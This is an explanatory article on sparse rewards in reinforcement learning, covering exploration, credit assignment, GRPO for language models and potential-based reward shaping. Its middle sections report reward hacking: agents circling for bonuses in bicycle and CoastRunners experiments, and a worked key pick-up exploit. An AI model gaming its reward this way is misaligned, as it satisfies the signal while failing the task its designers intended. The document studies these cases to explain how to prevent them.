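# Intrinsic rewards and step-by-step teacher feedback for agents that rarely see a reward

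## Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that write code or operate other software. In many of these tasks the only reward is an outcome reward, given for achieving the final result the designer wants. The reward is zero until, for example, the robot has put the object in the box or the finished program passes its tests. Such a reward is sparse, and an untrained agent may never earn it by chance. An agent that does earn it gets no indication of which earlier actions helped.

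Designers commonly add an internal reward for events along the way, such as picking up a key or meeting something new, or have a human or machine teacher judge the agent's individual steps. With either remedy, the agent may collect the extra signal and neglect the task.

### States, policies and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and in current systems a neural network usually computes it. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions of what a good policy maximises. The discounted return from a given moment is

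G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and keeps to its policy afterwards. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage: how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state.

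An agent learns by making rewarded actions more likely. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable. Q-learning keeps a table or network of estimates of Q(s,a). After every step, it moves the relevant estimate a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′,b), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action b in the next state s′. In their plain forms, both methods start with roughly random actions. If every reward so far has been zero, every estimate stays near zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

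The running example is a room with a key 10 steps from the start and a door 10 steps beyond the key. Opening the door with the key gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives a reward. The discount is 0.99 and an attempt stops after 100 steps. A perfect agent opens the door with its twentieth action, so its return from the start is 0.99¹⁹, or 0.83. An agent that opens the door with its hundredth action gets 0.37.

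How hard this room is depends on what happens after a wrong move, which the description doesn't specify. Suppose exactly one of four actions is right at each step. In a strict version, a wrong action ends the attempt, which isolates the difficulty of exploration (finding the reward at all). In a forgiving version, a wrong action leaves the agent where it was and wastes a step, which isolates the difficulty of credit assignment (working out which actions led to the reward).

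### Exploration: finding the reward at all

An agent acting at random in the strict room succeeds with probability (1/4)²⁰, so it needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average for one success. Most attempts end almost at once, so a simulator running a million moves a second would finish them in about 17 days. If the door were 10 steps further away, the same simulator would need about 49,000 years.

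If the agent also gets a reward at the key, it needs about 4¹⁰ attempts, or 1.05 million, to find the key. Once it has learned to reach the key reliably, it needs about as many again to find the door. The same simulator would finish both searches in about 13 seconds, not counting learning time. The entire speedup comes from adding the numbers of attempts for the two searches instead of multiplying them.

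Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, work through a similar calculation for the "blind cliff walk". At each of N positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The agent gets a reward only at the far end, and if it acts at random, it takes on the order of 2ᴺ steps to get there.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the usual test case for sparse rewards. The player moves through a series of rooms, collecting keys and other items while avoiding traps and opponents. The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the agent must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull, and climb up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each stage, and Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random play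 earns a reward about once in half a million steps. That rate is workable for systems that train on billions of frames, but the key is only the first reward of a long game, and later rewards need long sequences of their own.

The researchers got round this problem by recording one demonstration of the game and starting the agent near the end of it. They used an off-the-shelf learning algorithm, with the ordinary game score as the reward. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score on the remaining stretch, they moved the starting point back a little. In the first room, the agent starts one jump from the key, then halfway up the last ladder, then before the skull. On the cliff walk, the method reduces the training needed from exponential to quadratic in N. OpenAI's earlier announcement of the work, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), described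 the growth as linear. On the full game, the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 for the demonstration.

OpenAI took this as a sign that exploration is the harder part of such games. The inference seems fair, since only the starting points changed and the reward stayed as sparse as before. But some training runs failed to converge, and the method did not carry over to Gravitar and Pitfall. It also requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, which a physical robot does not have. Irpan (2018) raised the same objection to Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to states it has already found and explores from there. Stanley and Clune (2018) had announced it that November in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. Where restarts are impossible, a denser signal is one of the few options left.

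### Credit assignment: which actions mattered

In the strict room, a success is unambiguous because all 20 of its actions were right, but learning from it can still be slow. Plain one-step Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero needs 20 successes to carry the information back to the start. The first success changes only the estimate for the last action, and each later one reaches one step further back. These later successes take fewer attempts. Because the agent has learned the last move, the second success takes about 4¹⁹ attempts, the third about 4¹⁸, and so on, so together they add only about a third to the attempts needed for the first.

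In the forgiving room, a wrong move only wastes time, and a random agent opens the door within 100 steps in about nine attempts out of ten. Exploration is therefore easy, even though the reward is as sparse as in the strict room. But a typical successful attempt contains close to 80 moves, only 20 of which had any effect. A simple policy-gradient method that weights each action by the return that followed it will reinforce all 80.

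Averaging over many attempts eventually separates the useful moves from the wasted ones. For an agent that otherwise acts at random, the right first move raises the expected return by about 0.03 over a wasted one. Luck in the rest of the attempt, including the one-in-ten chance of running out of time, gives the return a standard deviation of about 0.15. Telling the two moves apart with any confidence therefore takes hundreds of attempts, for only one of the 20 decisions. A reward at the key would also help, because fewer random moves would separate an early action from the first reward it leads to. A teacher who marked each move right or wrong immediately would remove the wait.

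Most real tasks allow both serious and minor mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent loses a life if it mistimes its jump over the skull, but only loses time if it hesitates on a ladder.

### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

Rewarding the agent for the key trains it on something other than what the designer cares about, which is the door. Such a departure can help when time and computing power are limited, though it is roughly true that it could only hurt an agent with unlimited amounts of both.

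Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argued that limited agents are different. They separated two things that most work in the field treats as one: a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole history by the designer's standard, and the reward function r that the agent learns from. The best reward function is then

r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h),

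where h is the history that results when the agent learns from r, averaged over the environments it might face. Nothing requires r* to resemble F. Since a reward that simply pays out fitness is one of the candidates, the best candidate can never do worse than it.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, and the bird can see a worm only when standing on its square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The bird ate 1.09 worms on average when it was rewarded only for eating, far fewer than the 60.5 it ate when acting at random. Its learned model of the world had no memory of where the bird had just looked, so the model kept predicting food in places where the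 bird had once eaten, and the bird got stuck. The best reward function the researchers found put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same situation. With that reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

The extra reward here compensates for a limitation in the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this explanation in the same corridors, but with the worm visible and the agent able to plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. At intermediate depths the designed reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two more moves of lookahead would have. At a depth of 8 the agent could plan its way to the food from anywhere, and the advantage disappeared. In a version with the worm hidden again, an agent that properly tracked where the worm might be ate over 50% more than the one with the designed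 reward. Where a designer can fix the agent's limitation directly, that may well be better.

The guarantee about r* holds only for the best reward function in the set. The researchers found theirs by extensive search, scoring each candidate by the designer's true objective over whole simulated lifetimes. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this choice of reward the optimal reward problem. An engineer who adds one plausible bonus by hand has not solved that problem, so has no guarantee of doing better than with the plain outcome reward.

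### The added signals, and gaming

The training system computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience and adds it to the outcome reward, usually scaled by a weight that the designer sets. One common form is the novelty bonus, which is larger for situations the agent has rarely met or predicts badly. Another is the subgoal reward, which the agent receives for an intermediate event, such as picking up the key. Designers can also score every state and base the reward on changes in the score. One version of this method, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged.

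Writing such rewards by hand requires knowledge of the task, and sometimes of its solution. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of a reward for getting closer to a goal in a navigation task. To compute this reward, the designer needs the shortest path, which is what the agent is supposed to find.

In teacher feedback, a person or a model judges individual steps during training. For language models, the teacher is often a process reward model, a second model trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. Feedback of any kind is dense when it arrives at many or all steps of an attempt.

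Gaming, also known as reward hacking, means earning a reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. An early, mild case appeared in the 2009 experiments of Singh and colleagues. The agent lived in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, so a small reward for not being thirsty made sense. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. In the best one, the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being only hungry, and only a narrow range of penalties around that figure beat the best reward function that ignored thirst. Some of the others rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agent kept its thirst away but seldom ate.

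## Deciding whether a task needs a denser signal

A random agent almost never opens the door in the strict room but usually opens it in the forgiving one, although rewards are equally sparse in both. Sparsity alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a task needs extra rewards. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) reports that making a task's rewards denser can lower the agent's success rate. The untrained agent's success rate over many runs is a better guide.

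### Measuring the starting success rate

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so after 300 straight failures the true rate is probably below 1%. It's worth checking the scoring code before concluding that the task is too hard. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook organised around training runs that broke, lists the answer extractor among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero. The extractor reads the final answer out of a model's response, and if it fails, correct answers score zero too.

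If the agent never succeeds, its problem is exploration, and dividing the credit for a success more finely won't help. Easier tasks, demonstrations, and rewards for subgoals or novelty are worth trying because they can bring success within reach.

If the agent succeeds now and then but its success rate stays flat during training, it is probably failing to learn from its successes, which is a reason to give it feedback on individual steps. In this case, Verma suggests checking whether the agent can complete the task at all and how sparse the reward is, then points to on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token. If the success rate is rising at a tolerable cost, the designer can leave the reward alone.

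### When every attempt in a group fails

For language models the starting success rate has a very direct effect, because many of them learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of K answers, and a program typically scores each one 1 or 0. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the standard formula for the advantage of answer i:

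Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. The group mean does the job of a value function. Training makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely. If one answer out of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

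*I-SDPO* (2026) points out that if the model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The table gives the share of groups in which every attempt fails.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

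A larger group is more likely to include a correct answer, but at a 1% success rate the model still writes 100 answers on average for each correct one, whatever the group size.

An average success rate can also hide how often whole groups fail. Suppose the model never solves half of the problems and solves the other half 20% of the time. Its average is 10%, and at that rate the table predicts that 19% of groups of 16 will fail completely. The true figure is 51%, and nearly all of those groups come from the problems the model never solves. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. Some of that correlation is expected because a weaker model fails more problems.

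One common response is to discard groups with identical rewards and sample more problems to replace them. This stabilises training, but the model still has to write the discarded answers in full, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) observes. It also doesn't help with a problem the model never solves.

The discarded failures may contain useful information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts by a model that could run code. Four hit the 8,192-token limit without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth hit it after one failed call. The other three used all eight turns and settled on a faulty algorithm. GRPO gives all eight attempts an advantage of zero, but a teacher reading them could at least have suggested running code in the first four.

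### Step-level rewards at zero success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether denser signals help a model learn a task at which it never succeeds. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint, and it produced no correct paths at the start.

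The researchers tried four training methods. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by σ. VinePPO has the model finish the answer several times from each reasoning step, and credits the step with the change in the success rate. Rewarding Progress is similar, but a different policy, called the prover, finishes the answers. The last method rewards the model for getting at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage variety.

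All four stayed at zero. VinePPO failed because no completion succeeded either before or after any step, so every step received a credit of zero minus zero, which carried no information.

The failure of Rewarding Progress is harder to explain. Prakash and Buvanesh gave it stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps then earned a non-zero reward, but the model still solved nothing and often repeated characters until it ran out of space. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model.

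On a smaller graph, with three branches of three nodes, the model started with a success rate of about 20%, and all four methods worked. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, though its extra completions made each iteration roughly five times slower.

The experiment used one artificial puzzle and one small model, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several methods. VinePPO's failure should carry over to other tasks because it follows from how the method computes credit, but the trouble with the provers may not. No method rewarded the model for reaching a subgoal, such as choosing the right branch, so the experiment doesn't show whether subgoal rewards would help.

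### Where the outcome reward is enough

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-known success with an outcome reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that GRPO with a reward for correct final answers to mathematical problems was enough to produce long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek decided against a process reward model. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and R1's answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, average about 23,000 tokens.

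Whether a task needs a denser signal probably depends a great deal on how strong the model is at the start. Prakash and Buvanesh note that outcome rewards typically work when the model is already reasonably strong. A model that sometimes solves the training problems doesn't have an exploration problem, and with enough attempts it can average out the errors from crude credit assignment.

This approach is harder to use with agents that use tools. According to Zhang, their attempts take 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. A turn is one message or tool call followed by the environment's response. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. At a 1% success rate, such an agent would generate about 13 million tokens per success.

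Credit is also much harder to assign over 64 turns. A wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it. Discounting doesn't separate them, because language-model training commonly sets γ to 1 (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

### What theory says about outcome and step rewards

Step-by-step feedback makes learning much easier only under certain conditions. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each labelled only with its total reward, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* Their method fits a reward function for individual steps so that the sums match the recorded totals, then treats the fitted values as step labels.

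They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function misjudges a policy's expected total reward by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded attempts did. Learning from step rewards also needs more data as C grows. Learning from outcome labels therefore increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in H.

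A fitted function might assign too much reward to reaching the key and too little to the walk to the door, and still get every total right. If the recorded attempts reach the key by many routes and continue from it in many ways, all the totals can match only if the early error is nearly the same for every route and the later error offsets it for every continuation. Such an error doesn't change the ranking of policies.

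But the coverage condition is hard to meet. If the recorded attempts in the strict room came from a random agent, C for the perfect policy is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, so the theorem doesn't solve the exploration problem. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty with language models that act one token at a time. The state is then the entire text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can reach, so the data must cover whole attempts, and the required coverage can grow exponentially with their length.

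The theorem behind "no harder" ignores polynomial factors, so it also allows large practical differences. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that, for a chain of n steps, outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The advantage of step labels depends on the steps not being redundant. If a designer can't verify that, the paper recommends outcome supervision.

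In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that collect their own data. Under a related coverage condition, they again found outcome rewards almost as good as step rewards, with a gap of roughly a factor of H. They also constructed two-step problems where the condition fails and the gap is exponential.

In these problems the agent's first action picks one of many directions in a d-dimensional space, and one direction, v, is secretly the best. Let x be the cosine of the angle between the chosen direction and v, so that x is larger for directions closer to v. The average rewards are

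first step: (1 + x + b)/3

second step: (1 − x)/3

where b is a bonus of 1/3 if the agent picked v and zero otherwise. An agent that sees the second reward learns how close it came and can home in on v, using a number of attempts that grows roughly with d². An agent that sees only the total gets (2 + b)/3 on average, because x cancels. That is 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one, with no hint of which way to go. With 100 dimensions the construction allows about 640 million directions, and the agent has to try them more or less one by one.

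Both results can hold because this problem violates the coverage condition. Each direction leads to its own state, so no manageable set of attempts covers them all. The agent with step rewards succeeds without coverage by exploiting the simple relation between reward and direction. Adding the two rewards together destroys that relation. The outcome reward also isn't sparse here, since a wrong guess still earns 2/3 on average.

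An engineer needs to know whether intermediate feedback would provide information that the final result doesn't. The theorems compare a total reward with the individual rewards that add up to it. In the strict room, those rewards are 19 zeros and a 1, so seeing them separately doesn't help. But a teacher who knows the way to the door provides information that neither the total nor the individual rewards contain.

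### Remedies that add no reward

**Easier tasks.** In the graph experiment, adding easier problems worked where denser rewards had failed. When Prakash and Buvanesh trained with plain Dr. GRPO on an equal mixture of the hard graphs and graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard ones. Mixing in either of two other kinds of easy graph did not help. From graphs with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. On graphs with five branches of two nodes, it could look the answer up in the list of connections without searching. Mixing all the sizes together did work, so a designer may not need to guess the right difficulty in advance.

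**Demonstrations.** Salimans and Chen trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge by starting it near the end of a recorded game and then moving the start back. In a closely similar method for language models, the trainer gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and asks it to finish. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, adjusts the length of this beginning throughout training so that about half of the attempts succeed. In a group of eight attempts, four successes and four failures give 16 pairs of a success and a failure to compare, while a single success gives seven. When the success rate rises above half, the trainer supplies less of the solution, and towards the end of training it removes the help.

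On hard mathematics problems held back from training, this gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary GRPO for the same training compute, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters 1.6 times. The compute figures exclude initially measuring how hard the problems are, and the method needs a worked solution for every problem. But the final reward still depends only on whether the answer is right, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in reaching a success at all.

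**Relabelling failures.** Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. If an agent heading for the door only reaches the third square, the training system stores the attempt again with "reach the third square" as the goal and a reward of 1. Prakash and Buvanesh describe this as a way to learn from attempts that would otherwise give no signal.

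The method suits tasks such as moving an object to a chosen position, where every attempt ends somewhere and the agent can take the goal as an input. What the agent learns about nearby goals can then help it reach distant ones. The method is harder to apply where failures don't correspond to any useful goal. For example, a program that crashes is rarely the correct answer to some other request.

**Returning to promising states.** Go-Explore records the states it has reached and picks a promising one to continue from. Stanley and Clune announced that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge. In the strict room, an agent that always restarted from its furthest point would need about four tries for each of the 20 steps, or 80 in all, compared with 1.1 trillion attempts from the start.

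This kind of search saves effort only if the agent can easily return to a state and has some way to tell which states are promising. It also yields only a sequence of actions that reached the goal once, so if the environment varies between attempts, the agent still has to learn a policy that handles the variation.

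## Rewarding subgoals such as picking up a key

The simplest subgoal reward for the key-and-door room gives the agent 0.5 whenever it picks up the key. An agent that picks up the key on its tenth action and opens the door on its twentieth gets a discounted return of 0.5 × 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹, or 1.28.

But suppose the agent can drop the key and pick it up again in two steps. It can then collect the reward on its tenth action, its twelfth, and so on up to its hundredth. These 46 pick-ups earn a discounted return of 13.85, more than ten times the return for going to the door. The best policy under this reward never opens the door. Even when the agent has only ten steps left, just enough to reach the door, five more pick-ups are worth 0.96 and the door is worth 0.37.

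Shrinking the reward stops the agent from picking up the key repeatedly only if the reward becomes very small. Below about 0.19 per pick-up, the best plan includes the door, but the agent still keeps picking up the key until time is about to run out. Going straight to the door becomes the best plan only below about 0.018, because each extra pick-up delays the final reward by just two steps.

### Two agents that went in circles

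Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of every circle brought it nearer to the goal and earned a reward, and the rest carried no penalty.

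Klassen reduces the problem to a row of states in which every step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives -1. Each round trip therefore gives 1, so without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

The second case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along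 the track, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, which fits the agent's incentive to circle. But repairing the targets alone would not have made the agent race, because the score rewarded hitting targets and OpenAI had only assumed that it would reflect finishing the race. Potential-based shaping preserves whatever the outcome reward already favours, so the designer still has to supply an outcome reward that favours the intended behaviour.

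### Paying for changes in a score

The bicycle would have had no reason to circle if riding away from the goal had cost as much as riding towards it earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a shaping reward to each move from a state s to the next state s′:

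F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

The proof follows from adding up the shaping rewards over one attempt. Let the attempt pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. After discounting, the successive shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

and so on. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel, so if G is the return without shaping, the return with shaping is

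G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, the middle term is zero. It also goes to zero for an attempt that never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves G − Φ(s₀), and no action can change Φ(s₀) because it is fixed before the agent acts.

The same sum works from any state s and for any first action a. Under any policy, therefore, the shaped action value is

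Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in s, so the actions keep their order and their advantages. Because the identity holds for every policy, as Klassen notes, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment may still be able to use a different bonus, but only by checking that it works there. Later work has extended the construction to novelty bonuses.

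In the room, let Φ be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The table compares the resulting rewards with those of the naive design. The last two rows give discounted totals for a whole attempt.

| | 0.5 per pick-up | Φ = 0.5 while holding the key |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Carrying it for one step | 0 | −0.005 |
| Dropping it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Opening the door | 1 | 0.5 |
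| Going straight to the door | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| Picking up and dropping until time runs out | 13.85 | 0 |

Dropping the key one step after picking it up gives a reward of −0.5, which is −0.495 once discounted, so each cycle sums to zero. Going straight to the door returns 0.83, the same as without shaping. Shaping gives the agent part of this return ten steps earlier, then subtracts the same discounted amount while the agent carries the key and when it opens the door.

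### Which potential to use

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With that potential, every right action earns zero and every other action earns less, so the agent can judge each action immediately. A designer who knew this function would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate may be good enough.

Klassen describes two examples from the 1999 paper. In the first, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner and receives a reward of −1 for every step. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per step. The estimated number of steps left is therefore the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is minus that number. The researchers tried this potential at full and half strength.

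In the second example the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If it has collected n flags, and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The formula is based on the assumptions that the task has five equal stages and that the agent is, on average, halfway through the current one. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. The potential must be a function of the state, so the state has to record which flags the agent already has. Ng, Harada and Russell reported that potentials built from distances and subgoals could substantially reduce learning time.

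### When an attempt ends

The proof holds only if the potential is zero at the end of an attempt, which designers can easily overlook. In the room, an agent that is still holding the key after its hundredth action should lose the 0.5 at that point. If the program leaves the potential at 0.5, the agent keeps 0.18 in discounted reward for an attempt that achieved nothing.

Such an error can reverse the agent's preferences. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

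An earlier remedy set the shaping reward for the last move to zero. Grześ shows that this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have the same misleading potentials. The program has to set the final potential to zero instead. A state where one attempt ends can keep its usual potential when another attempt passes through it.

The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an attempt short. Grześ assumes that the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending and expects no further reward. Some training programs instead add the estimated value of the last state, as though the attempt had continued. In that case the last state should keep its usual potential, because the estimate already has that potential subtracted from it.

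### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For agents that learn action values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial value estimates. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a Q-learning agent that starts with estimates Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward with one that starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

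Suppose that the second agent's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ(s) in every state, as they are at the start. Both agents now take action a in state s, receive the reward r and arrive in s′. The first agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)

The second agent has no shaping reward, but its estimates for s′ and s are higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s), respectively. Substituting these gives the same expression, so both agents make the same correction and the gap stays at Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later step.

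The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing their estimates. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions work this way, including taking the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally. For an agent with a table of estimates, Wiewiora therefore recommends initializing the table with the potential and leaving the reward unchanged. Setting a chosen starting value for every state is much harder with a neural network, so the shaping reward is a practical substitute.

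The equivalence also explains how shaping can help without any knowledge of where the key is. In the strict room, where a wrong action ends the attempt, let Φ be 0.5 everywhere until the attempt ends. Shaping then adds −0.5 to the reward for a wrong action and −0.005 for a right one. A Q-learning agent that replaces its old estimate after each step and always chooses the action with the highest estimate would try each of the three wrong actions at each of the 20 positions at most once, so it would open the door after at most 60 failures. Without shaping, a wrong action and an untried one both have an estimate of zero, so the agent again needs a trillion attempts.

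Starting every estimate at 0.5 would have the same effect. Researchers call this an optimistic start, because the agent expects more than it has found so far and keeps trying alternatives. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in environments without randomness, an agent with an optimistic start reaches the goal in a time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while an agent whose estimates start too low can take exponential time. The count of 60 depends on a table with one entry for each state and action, because a neural network that lowers its estimate in one state also changes its estimates in others.

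### Slow learning with a perfect potential

The policy theorem does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy quickly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this on a 25 by 25 grid with the ideal potential, the value function of the best policy. When all the action values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it improved quickly but took longer to stabilize, and offsetting the starting values from zero by only 0.01 removed that problem.

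Starting the agent's value estimates at 1 fails because every action, including the right one, turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. Starting them at −1 fails because even a poor action turns out better than estimated, so the agent repeats whichever one it tried first.

Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential from the same reasoning. If the action values start at zero and only reaching the goal is rewarded, the first success should raise the agent's estimate and an ending without success should lower it. In the room, opening the door gives a reward of 1 − Φ after shaping, and running out of time gives −Φ. The potential should therefore lie between 0 and 1, the size of the final reward. If Φ were 2 while the agent held the key, opening the door for the first time would give a reward of −1, and the agent would avoid the door until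 its estimates for the other actions had fallen even lower. The shaping would leave the best policy unchanged but delay the agent in learning it.

Discounting causes another difficulty for potentials that rise gradually. A step from a state with potential Φ(s) earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than

Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ

If a potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, each correct step raises it by 0.001. With γ at 0.99, that increase outweighs the discounting only while the potential is below about 0.1. For the remaining nine-tenths of the route, the agent gets a small negative reward for every step forward. Steps backward get a more negative reward, so the actions are still ranked correctly, but an untried action with an estimated value of zero looks better than the one that leads to the goal.

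When the starting values are known, Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential by a constant to compensate. The shift cannot apply to states where attempts end, because their potential must stay at zero. It can therefore make all endings, including the one at the goal, look attractive or bad at first.

Outside grid worlds, potential-based shaping may be only slightly faster than ordinary shaping. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared the two on a humanoid robot and found that training converged only marginally faster with potential-based rewards. However, these rewards were much less sensitive to their scale. That could matter more to an engineer than speed, because finding the right weight for each bonus takes many training runs.

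### When the shaping cancels out

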